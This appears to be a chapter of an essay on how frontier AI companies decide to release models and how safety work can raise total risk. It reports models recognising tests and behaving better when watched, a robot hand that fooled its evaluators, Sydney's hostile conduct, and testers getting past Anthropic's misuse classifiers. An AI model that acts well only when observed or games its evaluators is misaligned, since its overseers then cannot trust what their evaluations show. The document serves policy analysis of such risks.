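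If gpt-oss had reached High capability, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that survive retraining, and nobody had a dependable method for that. In practice, the company could therefore satisfy its rule only if the model scored below the threshold. In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release to allow for more safety tests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers trained private versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. Testing the original model's refusals would have revealed little, since an attacker could remove them. The researchers were imitating an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

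They compared these versions with o3, a model OpenAI offered only through its own services and had judged below High capability. In biology, they also compared the versions with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
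| Open-weight models | The most capable in general, but on most tests another model came close | Not compared |

The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. On a new test that involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models even before the extra training. In the simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints.

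OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

This was a much better test than counting refusals. It also put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in the comparison with rival open-weight models, because the researchers gave those models no such training and so probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. But the researchers warn that they may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because their training data were limited and a determined attacker might build better tools around the model. The tests also consisted mostly of harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon, so scores are only indirect evidence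 of what a terrorist could do.

OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, a safeguard that retraining might not easily undo. Discouragingly, the study found that the filter did not seem to have made the model noticeably less capable in biology. It did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had included about twice as much biology.

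### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods before the release. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed. Some of the recommendations led to better evidence. After METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in biological procedures, OpenAI fixed a version that had overstated the models' performance and retested them all.

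ProtocolQA mattered a lot because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already outperformed the expert benchmark. A model that matches o3 is therefore not well below the threshold. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology.

METR also asked for the criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could therefore check the measurements but not the thresholds. By contrast, Virginia's 98% standard for police facial recognition was public, though it measured the wrong thing.

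The review was narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR writes that these terms did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the study.

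The tests would probably have stopped the release only if the results had been clearly bad. OpenAI had announced in March that it would publish an open-weight model, and Chinese companies were attracting developers with theirs. Still, the public got a detailed study it would not otherwise have had, including evidence that the data filter had little effect.

### Little worse than what is already available

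OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself and how much danger it would add to what people could already download, which is known as its marginal risk. For a single decision, considering marginal risk makes sense. If an attacker can already get the same help from DeepSeek R1, keeping gpt-oss private protects nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

The standard works badly when many companies apply it in turn. Suppose High capability corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Five companies then release models one after another, each scoring four points more than the best one available. Each company can truthfully say its release made little difference, but the fifth model scores 60. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous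 level "even without any clear step change improvements".

It also lets the least cautious developer set the baseline for everyone else. Once one company has released a model without testing it properly, a careful company can test its own, find that it is no worse, and feel justified in releasing it. The first company can then cite the second company's release to defend its own.

Test scores also leave out some of the difference a release makes. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre chip, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs many. If two models give equally good answers, the cheaper and more convenient one will reach more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores and that ease of use could matter.

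An absolute limit prevents the ratchet if the company keeps to it. OpenAI would not have released gpt-oss at High capability, however good its rivals' models were. But its framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These are sensible precautions, but OpenAI's limit still depends partly on what its competitors do.

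### Claude Opus 4 and its stricter safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with Level 3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It had determined that no earlier model reached the threshold for these safeguards. It concluded that it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model reached the threshold.

One reason was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who could also consult Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. Each group had about ten people or fewer, so the figures are rough. Anthropic counted its uncertainty against the model, as Amsterdam's officials had done with theirs.

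The Level 3 safeguards included better security against theft of the model and misuse classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's responses, and block exchanges that would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic published tests of the method on an earlier Claude model before it released Opus 4.

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 183 people, an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Nobody found one method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions |
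| Revised version, automated | 10,000 attempts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, an estimated 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked throughout |

The prototype survived its test partly because it refused too much. It blocked so many harmless requests, and cost so much to run, that Anthropic could not have put it in a product. Adding the revised version to the model raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing needs by about 24%. As with the thresholds for police cameras, the strongest protection and practical use required different settings.

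A success rate of 4.4% is a big improvement, but an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though, and an attacker would need many correct answers. Anthropic can also ban an account that keeps setting off the classifiers, an option OpenAI gave up when it published gpt-oss.

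The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic had aimed the classifiers mainly at biological ones. Soon after the release, Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, announced that a colleague had spent six hours getting past the safeguards and obtained pages of instructions for making a chemical weapon.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic also amended its policy so that the Level 3 security standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model. The change may have been reasonable, since such theft is very hard to prevent, but it narrowed a requirement that the company would soon have to meet.

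The release still looks like a fairly good example of an if-then rule working. The rule led Anthropic to build and pay for safeguards that most of its competitors did not have, and to publish results that its critics could use. It delayed the model's release only briefly, if at all, because engineers had begun work on the safeguards well before the company needed them.

### From a promise to pause to an actual pause

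Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy went further and committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Like OpenAI's framework, the policy had an exception based on what competitors did. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and began to distinguish the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it thought the whole industry needed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while others continued.

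Kaplan applies the same marginal-risk standard to a company's whole research programme. His reasoning may well be correct, since a pause by one company could hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic had anticipated competitors, since its old policy already had an exception for them. The company withdrew its promise when keeping it became a disadvantage, which was the only time the promise would have mattered.

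Companies can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations, including large technology companies. The aim was to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A restricted release prevents more misuse than a filter does, because most attackers never get access. It also lets a private company decide which organisations can repair their systems first.

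In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed several steps. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

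The hold on releases is the strongest evidence that the rule can still constrain Anthropic. The company tested a safeguard, found it inadequate and postponed products it could have sold. Its classifiers had been adequate for Opus 4 but were not for later models. But Anthropic set the standard that the classifiers failed, and it will also decide when they have met it.

The six-week delay was a separate decision, though Johnson's article conflates the two. It concerns pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.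 Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay.

The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

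Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. If Anthropic continued this practice, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model and estimated a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

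These are estimates from a model of events that have not happened, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. They also measure only lost time, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it hardly slows anything down. But if the aim is to give society longer to prepare, Häggström has good reason to call the 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

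Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company was simply between training runs and would use its computers for something else. Another, who took the delay more seriously, wrote that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from improving its models to safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded.

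### What interpretability adds to a release decision

In all these tests, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether this is happening, but interpretability tools can help. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to recognising a test. They suppressed these patterns and ran some of the tests again. The model behaved somewhat worse, but still about as well as earlier Claude models or better. The experiment showed that recognising the tests had improved the model's results, and gave a rough idea of how much.

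The tools can also reduce the computation that safeguards require. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version of its classifiers that used the model's internal activity for part of the screening, and reported that this helped reduce the extra computation to about 1%.

In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving feasible, and that monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's products. But he does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

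Interpretability therefore gives a company better reasons to hold a model back than to release it. Evidence that a model is planning to deceive its testers is important even if the tool that found it often misses such plans. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed the deception, and nobody can yet say how likely the second explanation is. In the essay Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it" and partly on whether they are willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

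### Companies that write their own conditions

The case for if-then rules depends on binding conditions and public evidence. Anthropic can cite the Level 3 safeguards, the postponed releases and its refusal to drop its restrictions on military use when the Pentagon threatened it. It has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its own employees have. METR will learn far more from this access than from a 14-day list of recommendations.

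Amodei states this position in almost the same terms as critics of safety work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes him as writing that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work is enough, because otherwise he could not justify Anthropic's participation in the race. He also thinks Anthropic's standard of care is still far too low.

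*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a system in which a company could deploy a model only if outside auditors found its safety case convincing. A safety case is a structured argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve. He expects the result to be a kind of safetywashing, in which work that does little to reduce risk passes for a safety contribution and companies carry on with "a stamp of approval".

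This seems right about loss of control but too pessimistic about misuse. Anthropic could pay hundreds of people to attack its classifiers and count how many succeeded. The results were imperfect but informative, and an auditor could have set a pass mark. No comparable test exists for whether a model smarter than its testers would turn against them. Westover also points out that blocking deployments does not prevent the theft of an unreleased dangerous model. In addition, a company that waits to stop until it reaches the danger may be unable to do so in time.

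On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge is that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's abandoned commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Signatories included both Max Tegmark, who wants much stricter limits on AI, and people who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures isn't evidence of much agreement about what Anthropic should do instead. The criticism of the abandoned commitments is fair, because the public can't rely on a condition in a crisis if the company can drop it once it becomes burdensome. Such a condition only reflects the company's current intentions.

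Anthropic announced its delays 12 days later, amid what Nolan calls mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The criticism may have influenced the announcement, but pretraining had been due to start in November, so the company may have decided to delay it before the statement appeared.

A law could make the conditions harder to drop. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for breaking it. But the companies still write the frameworks and can amend them if they publish their reasons. Amodei wants federal law to go further. In the passages Lifland quotes, he proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both, but he expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable because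 no one knows much about measuring such risks.

For now the federal government relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence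 that the technology works as intended. Audits can build that confidence even when they are not thorough.

The companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards will follow in January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors will apply. An auditor may still find faults that a company's own staff missed or preferred not to report. But since the Accord is voluntary, an auditor can stop a release only if the company agrees.

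## When a safety improvement raises total risk

Anthropic's misuse classifiers made each conversation with Claude Opus 4 safer and met the company's condition for releasing the model. A safeguard can work as intended and still increase total harm if it leads people to use the system much more.

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use, so it rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than harm per use falls. If people use a system 100,000 times a year and one use in 1,000 harms someone, the system causes 100 harms a year. If engineers then cut the rate fivefold, to one in 5,000, and the safer system attracts so many customers that use grows tenfold, it causes 200 harms a year.

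The improvement may still be worth having, because benefits grow with use too. The extra 900,000 uses bring 100 extra harms, or one for every 9,000. If the system finds tumours that doctors miss, that trade-off is probably worthwhile. If it flags customers who might steal, and each harm is a false accusation, it probably isn't, particularly since the benefit goes to the shops rather than to the customers who are accused.

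A safety improvement usually makes each use of a system less harmful in one way, but wider use multiplies every kind of harm. False alerts from London's police cameras fell even as the cameras scanned more people, but the extra scanning intruded on more innocent passers-by.

This arithmetic suits small, frequent harms. For a system that might cause one enormous disaster, it matters more whether anyone deploys it at all.

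### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe an AI system that would be very profitable but might cause a large accident or help someone misuse it on a large scale. If the system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer holds it back, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, the developer deploys it and society is mostly fine. The dangerous valley is the range in between, where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for everyone else. Improving a system from very unsafe to fairly unsafe can therefore do harm by getting it deployed.

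Some simple algebra shows how wide the valley is. The formulas and figures are the author's own. Let *p* be the probability that the system causes a disaster, *L* the loss to society if it does, and *k* the share of that loss that falls on the developer. The system brings a benefit of *Bd* to the developer and *Bs* to society as a whole, including the developer. Then:

- the developer gains by deploying if *p* is below *Bd/(kL)*
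- society gains if *p* is below *Bs/L*

Suppose *Bd* is 10, *Bs* is 20, *L* is 1,000 and *k* is 0.1. The developer's limit is 10% and society's is 2%, so the valley lies between them.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the developer deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 − 15 = −5 | 20 − 150 = −130 | No |
| 5% | 10 − 5 = +5 | 20 − 50 = −30 | Yes |
| 1% | 10 − 1 = +9 | 20 − 10 = +10 | Yes |

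At a 15% risk, the system is not deployed and nobody gains or loses. Cutting the risk to 5% leads to a deployment that leaves society 30 worse off, while cutting it to 1% leaves society 10 better off.

The valley exists only if the developer's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss. Here the developer gets half the benefit and bears a tenth of the loss. If the law made it pay half the loss, its limit would fall to 2%, the same as society's. If it had to pay the whole loss, its limit would be 1%, and it would hold back some systems that society would be better off having.

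However, liability may not be enough, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block deployments that carry more risk than society will accept. They add that regulators and anyone else who influences the decision can fall into the valley too. They also recommend strict security around model weights, because a thief may be more reckless than the developer.

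Safety research can stall when a system is safe enough to deploy but still risky, because a developer that has deployed at 5% risk has little reason to keep going. Reducing the risk from 5% to 1% would be worth 40 to society but only 4 to the developer, so if the work cost 10, the developer would not pay for it. This is a good argument for publicly funding the later, less profitable stages of safety research.

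Guest and colleagues think the same problem can arise before deployment, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training. Safety work might then lead a company to start or continue a training run that it should have put off.

### If someone would deploy it anyway

The example assumes that a 15% risk would have kept the system out of use. Often it wouldn't, because the developer underestimates the risk or a less careful company is about to release something similar. If someone would have deployed the system at 15%, society would have lost 130, so reducing the risk to 5% saves 100.

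A researcher usually doesn't know which of these situations applies. If *q* is the chance that someone would have deployed the system anyway, the work has an expected value of 100*q* − 30(1 − *q*). This is positive when *q* is above 30/130, or about 23%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the work reduces the risk.

| Risk falls from 15% to | Effect if the work triggers deployment | Effect if someone would deploy anyway | Break-even chance |
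|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | −70 | +60 | 54% |
| 5% | −30 | +100 | 23% |
| 3% | −10 | +120 | 8% |
| 1% | +10 | +140 | none needed |

The benefit of safety work is therefore most doubtful when it gets a system just past the developer's threshold for release. Unfortunately, a company whose own rules require a certain test score before release will tend to pay for just enough work to reach that score.

Whatever the size of the benefits, as long as they are not negative, the break-even chance is never higher than the new risk divided by the old one. Halving the risk is therefore worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that someone would have deployed the system anyway, and dividing it by ten is worthwhile if the chance is at least 10%. By this rule of thumb, most substantial safety improvements to commercial products look worthwhile, because competitors are quite likely to release something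 similar regardless. Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF rested partly on such a claim.

The rule doesn't account for timing. Safety work may only bring forward, by a year, a deployment that would have happened anyway. Society then loses any precautions it would have taken in that year, but it may also gain a year of benefits.

### False assurance

So far the developer has known the true risk. If safety work makes the risk look smaller than it is, the result can be worse than the valley. Suppose the true risk falls only from 15% to 12%, but the tests persuade the developer and everyone else that it is 5%. The developer deploys, with an expected loss of 100 for society and 2 for itself. An accurate test would have left the developer better off, whereas in the valley it knowingly profits at other people's expense.

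Guest and colleagues describe several ways a safety improvement can raise total risk. In the simplest, training makes a system only appear to do what people want. They cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. In another, a safeguard covers one danger and decision-makers assume it covers the rest. Their example is a model that has learned not to help with viruses but would still help with other pathogens. A tester used a similar gap in Anthropic's classifiers to obtain instructions for a chemical weapon from Opus 4.

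A technique may also work on today's systems and fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make Sydney, its hostile Bing chatbot, behave much better, and that the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world. Sydney's behaviour showed the public that companies could lose control of their chatbots, and it did little damage. If Sydney had been polite, people might have thought the problem was solved.

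This is plausible about Sydney but dangerous as a principle, because a company could use it to excuse almost any careless release, and it only works while the failures are minor. As a less drastic remedy, Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they expect a technique to keep working as models become more capable. They also want developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a deployment, for example by running the model on their own servers, to limit the damage when an assurance turns out to be false.

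### Problems that decision-makers can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, extended the worry from particular systems to the choice of research topics. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. They overlook an illegible problem because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

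Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent catastrophe and may even do harm. Making an illegible problem legible gives decision-makers a new reason to wait, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem.

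The earlier figures can illustrate this. Suppose the 15% risk consists of 12 points from a problem everyone can see and 3 from one that only a few researchers understand. The developer sees a risk of 12%, which is above its limit, and waits. If researchers solve the visible problem first, the developer sees no risk and deploys at a true risk of 3%, which leaves society worse off by 10. If they do the same research in the opposite order, the developer still sees 12% after they solve the hidden problem, so it keeps waiting. Once they solve the visible problem too, it deploys safely, which leaves society better off by 20.

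Dai was slow to give examples of illegible problems, reasoning that most readers would fail to understand them or deny that they were real. Legible problems are easier to illustrate. For example, most AI companies would hold back a model that said it wanted to exterminate humanity or that helped terrorists build biological weapons. As an illegible problem, commenters suggested gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society even though AI systems do as their owners ask. But legibility depends on the audience. One commenter pointed out that some groups of researchers already find gradual disempowerment obvious, while others think the problem disappears once AI is under control.

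Dai had the idea after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field but felt bad about the news without knowing why, and concluded that the field had been missing philosophers working on the illegible problems. A commenter replied that working at Anthropic might be a way to make such problems legible to the people there, and Dai hoped Carlsmith would do so.

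One of the first replies, apparently from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, expressed suspicion of arguments that people should avoid an improvement because others will respond to it badly. The standard answer to such arguments is "good things are good", which the commenter did not necessarily endorse. His own concern was that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the main example.

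Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could use the same slogan, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable. The commenter saw a difference, because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous systems. Dai replied that a theoretical advance doesn't build them, and that even a dangerous model does no harm until somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

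"Good things are good" is a sensible default when nobody can predict how others will respond. But when a company follows an if-then rule, it is easy to predict that making the required safeguards work will lead to the release.

Other commenters doubted that visible problems stop anyone. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone clearly showed that it had a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third argued that if Carlsmith did not work on the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model should behave, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

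Dai replied by narrowing the claim to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". This saves the argument but makes it apply to much less research. The commenters were in effect saying that *q* is close to 1 for most safety problems, and they are probably right about much ordinary work on chatbots. Anthropic's misuse classifiers are an exception, because engineers who improve them will reduce misuse and also end the company's pause on releasing new frontier models.

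One reader said the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction. That seems like the wrong lesson, because such safeguards can prevent deaths directly and already protect models in use.

Dai also restated an objection from Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as controlling current models, before they can make progress on a less legible one, such as controlling models that people can't evaluate. Dai would respond by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. A commenter added that researchers can often make the most progress on a danger once they can demonstrate it in experiments, which is also when everyone else can see it. If that is right, a rule against working on legible problems would steer people away from problems just as they became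 solvable.

In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests more generally that decision-makers should understand that there are probably important problems they and their advisers can't see. This makes it very risky to base deployment decisions only on the visible ones. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the expected load. But the size of the safety margin is hard to justify. In the example above, adding 3 points for hidden problems would give the right answer, but nobody would know to add 3 instead of 1 or 10. An official could also cite unknown problems to refuse any system forever.

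### No field is safe in itself

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued more broadly that no technical field is certain to help humanity, not even AI safety or alignment. Many technical researchers would like to find such a field so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. But whether an idea helps depends on who takes it up and what they do with it. An AI that reliably obeys its users can help them build something dangerous, and tools for understanding a model can help engineers build the next one faster.

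Guest and colleagues give examples of both. They call the first the bad principal problem, because aligning a system with someone who wants to misuse it makes the misuse easier. For the second, they cite researchers who credited mechanistic interpretability with inspiring a way for language models to handle longer texts. But they suspect that such accidental help is usually small, because so many people are trying to make models more capable.

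*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers avoid advancing general capabilities where they can, and that they report any capability gains along with their safety results so that others can judge whether total risk has fallen. Making a model more truthful, for instance, may also make it more capable in general, which could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

Taken literally, Critch's claim is true of nearly everything. Antibiotics, for example, have kept invading armies healthy, but that is a poor reason to give up medicine. The claim doesn't show that safety research is more likely to do harm than other research, or identify which kinds of safety research are more likely to do harm. It does mean that a good technical result isn't enough to show that the work reduces risk. The argument also needs a claim about how companies, governments and users will behave,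 which may be wrong even if the technical result is right.

### Races between states

Competition affects how developers respond to safer technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, analyses a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states. Waiting gives a state time to learn how to deploy the technology safely, but the rival may win first. The model assumes that losing is always less bad for a state than a disaster.

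In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts with a technical lead. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that each deployment of the most powerful version available to them causes a disaster.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait at first. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. |
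| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. |

Research that reduces the risk from just above 20% to just below it makes an eventual disaster more likely, because the states become bolder. The same happens at 17%. Below 17%, the states are already as reckless as they can be, so any further improvement reduces the total risk. A race is therefore least dangerous when the technology is either very safe or so dangerous that nobody wants to use it.

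Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies. States desperate to win will deploy a dangerous technology anyway, so a safety improvement has less room to make them more reckless. In the valley example, if being beaten by a rival would mean a loss of 8 for the developer, its limit rises from 10% to 18%. It then deploys at 15% whether or not anyone improves the system, and reducing the risk to 5% saves 100. But in the model, more hostility never reduces the total risk and sometimes increases it.

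Stafford and colleagues also considered a version in which a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it, and found similar results. This weakens the case that liability alone would solve the problem. Even a developer that would have to pay for its own disasters may take too much risk if it fears losing.

The 17% and 20% figures come from numbers the researchers chose for this example and are not estimates for any real weapon. The researchers also looked only at the least dangerous way each race could go, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* says in its abstract that risk compensation will leave the benefit of safety improvements "attenuated or reversed" when rivals aren't already deploying the riskiest technologies. If the benefit is attenuated, the improvement still helps, but by less than engineers would expect.

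The states in the model also know exactly how far their rival has got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) presents a different, peer-reviewed model in which states may not know this. Learning about a rival can make them more cautious if one side turns out to be far ahead, or more reckless if the two are close. On balance, open information was less dangerous than private information, except in races where a small lead is almost enough to win.

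*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a simulated race chose between safe development and faster but riskier development. The experiment was designed to compare how the level of risk, participants' own attitude to risk and their position in the race influenced their choices. As the title indicates, falling behind led participants to develop less safely. If real developers also respond mostly to their position, making a technology safer will change their behaviour less than the Stafford model implies, and more of the safety gain will remain.

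A laboratory game is very different from the situation of a company with investors or a state with an army. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that race models apply to real development only if their assumptions hold, and that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result. For example, a company that wants to sell AI to hospitals may get further ahead by being careful.

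Major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough even though large risks remain. Based on their model, Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing safety results until they add up to a large reduction in risk. Another option they offer is to make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states prefer it to the dangerous one.

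### Evidence from the roads

Risk compensation has a longer history in road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safer cars had failed to reduce road deaths, because drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully. By his account, the rules mostly protected drivers and put pedestrians in more danger.

Later researchers have often found much smaller effects. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American laws requiring seat belt use. If belts made people drive recklessly, the laws should have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's belt does not protect. Cohen and Einav found no clear evidence of this and concluded that the laws had saved lives overall.

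If a safety improvement would save 100 lives with no change in behaviour, but bolder driving causes 40 extra deaths, the offset is 40%. Total deaths rise only if the offset is more than 100%, which the evidence from roads suggests is unusual.

But drivers differ from AI developers in two ways. Drivers are likely to be in any crash they cause, so they bear much of the harm from taking more risk, while an AI company may bear only a small share of the harm it causes. Drivers can also adjust their speed a little at a time, while a company's decision to release a model is closer to all or nothing. A small change in safety can therefore have a large effect.

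Most people would have driven with or without seat belts, so road safety is a good guide to AI systems that are already in wide use. If a company improves the filters on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some of them may trust it too much and check its answers less often, but most of the benefit will probably remain. The comparison works poorly for a model that the company is holding back until the filters work, because that model has no users to protect yet. Any harm it does after release is new, unless someone else would have released something just as dangerous.

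## How a researcher can tell which effect their work is having

Researchers often don't know at first whether their work protects people who already use a system or helps release one that would otherwise stay out of use. Finding out early helps, because the work is easiest to change before anyone has paid for a result.

### Before starting

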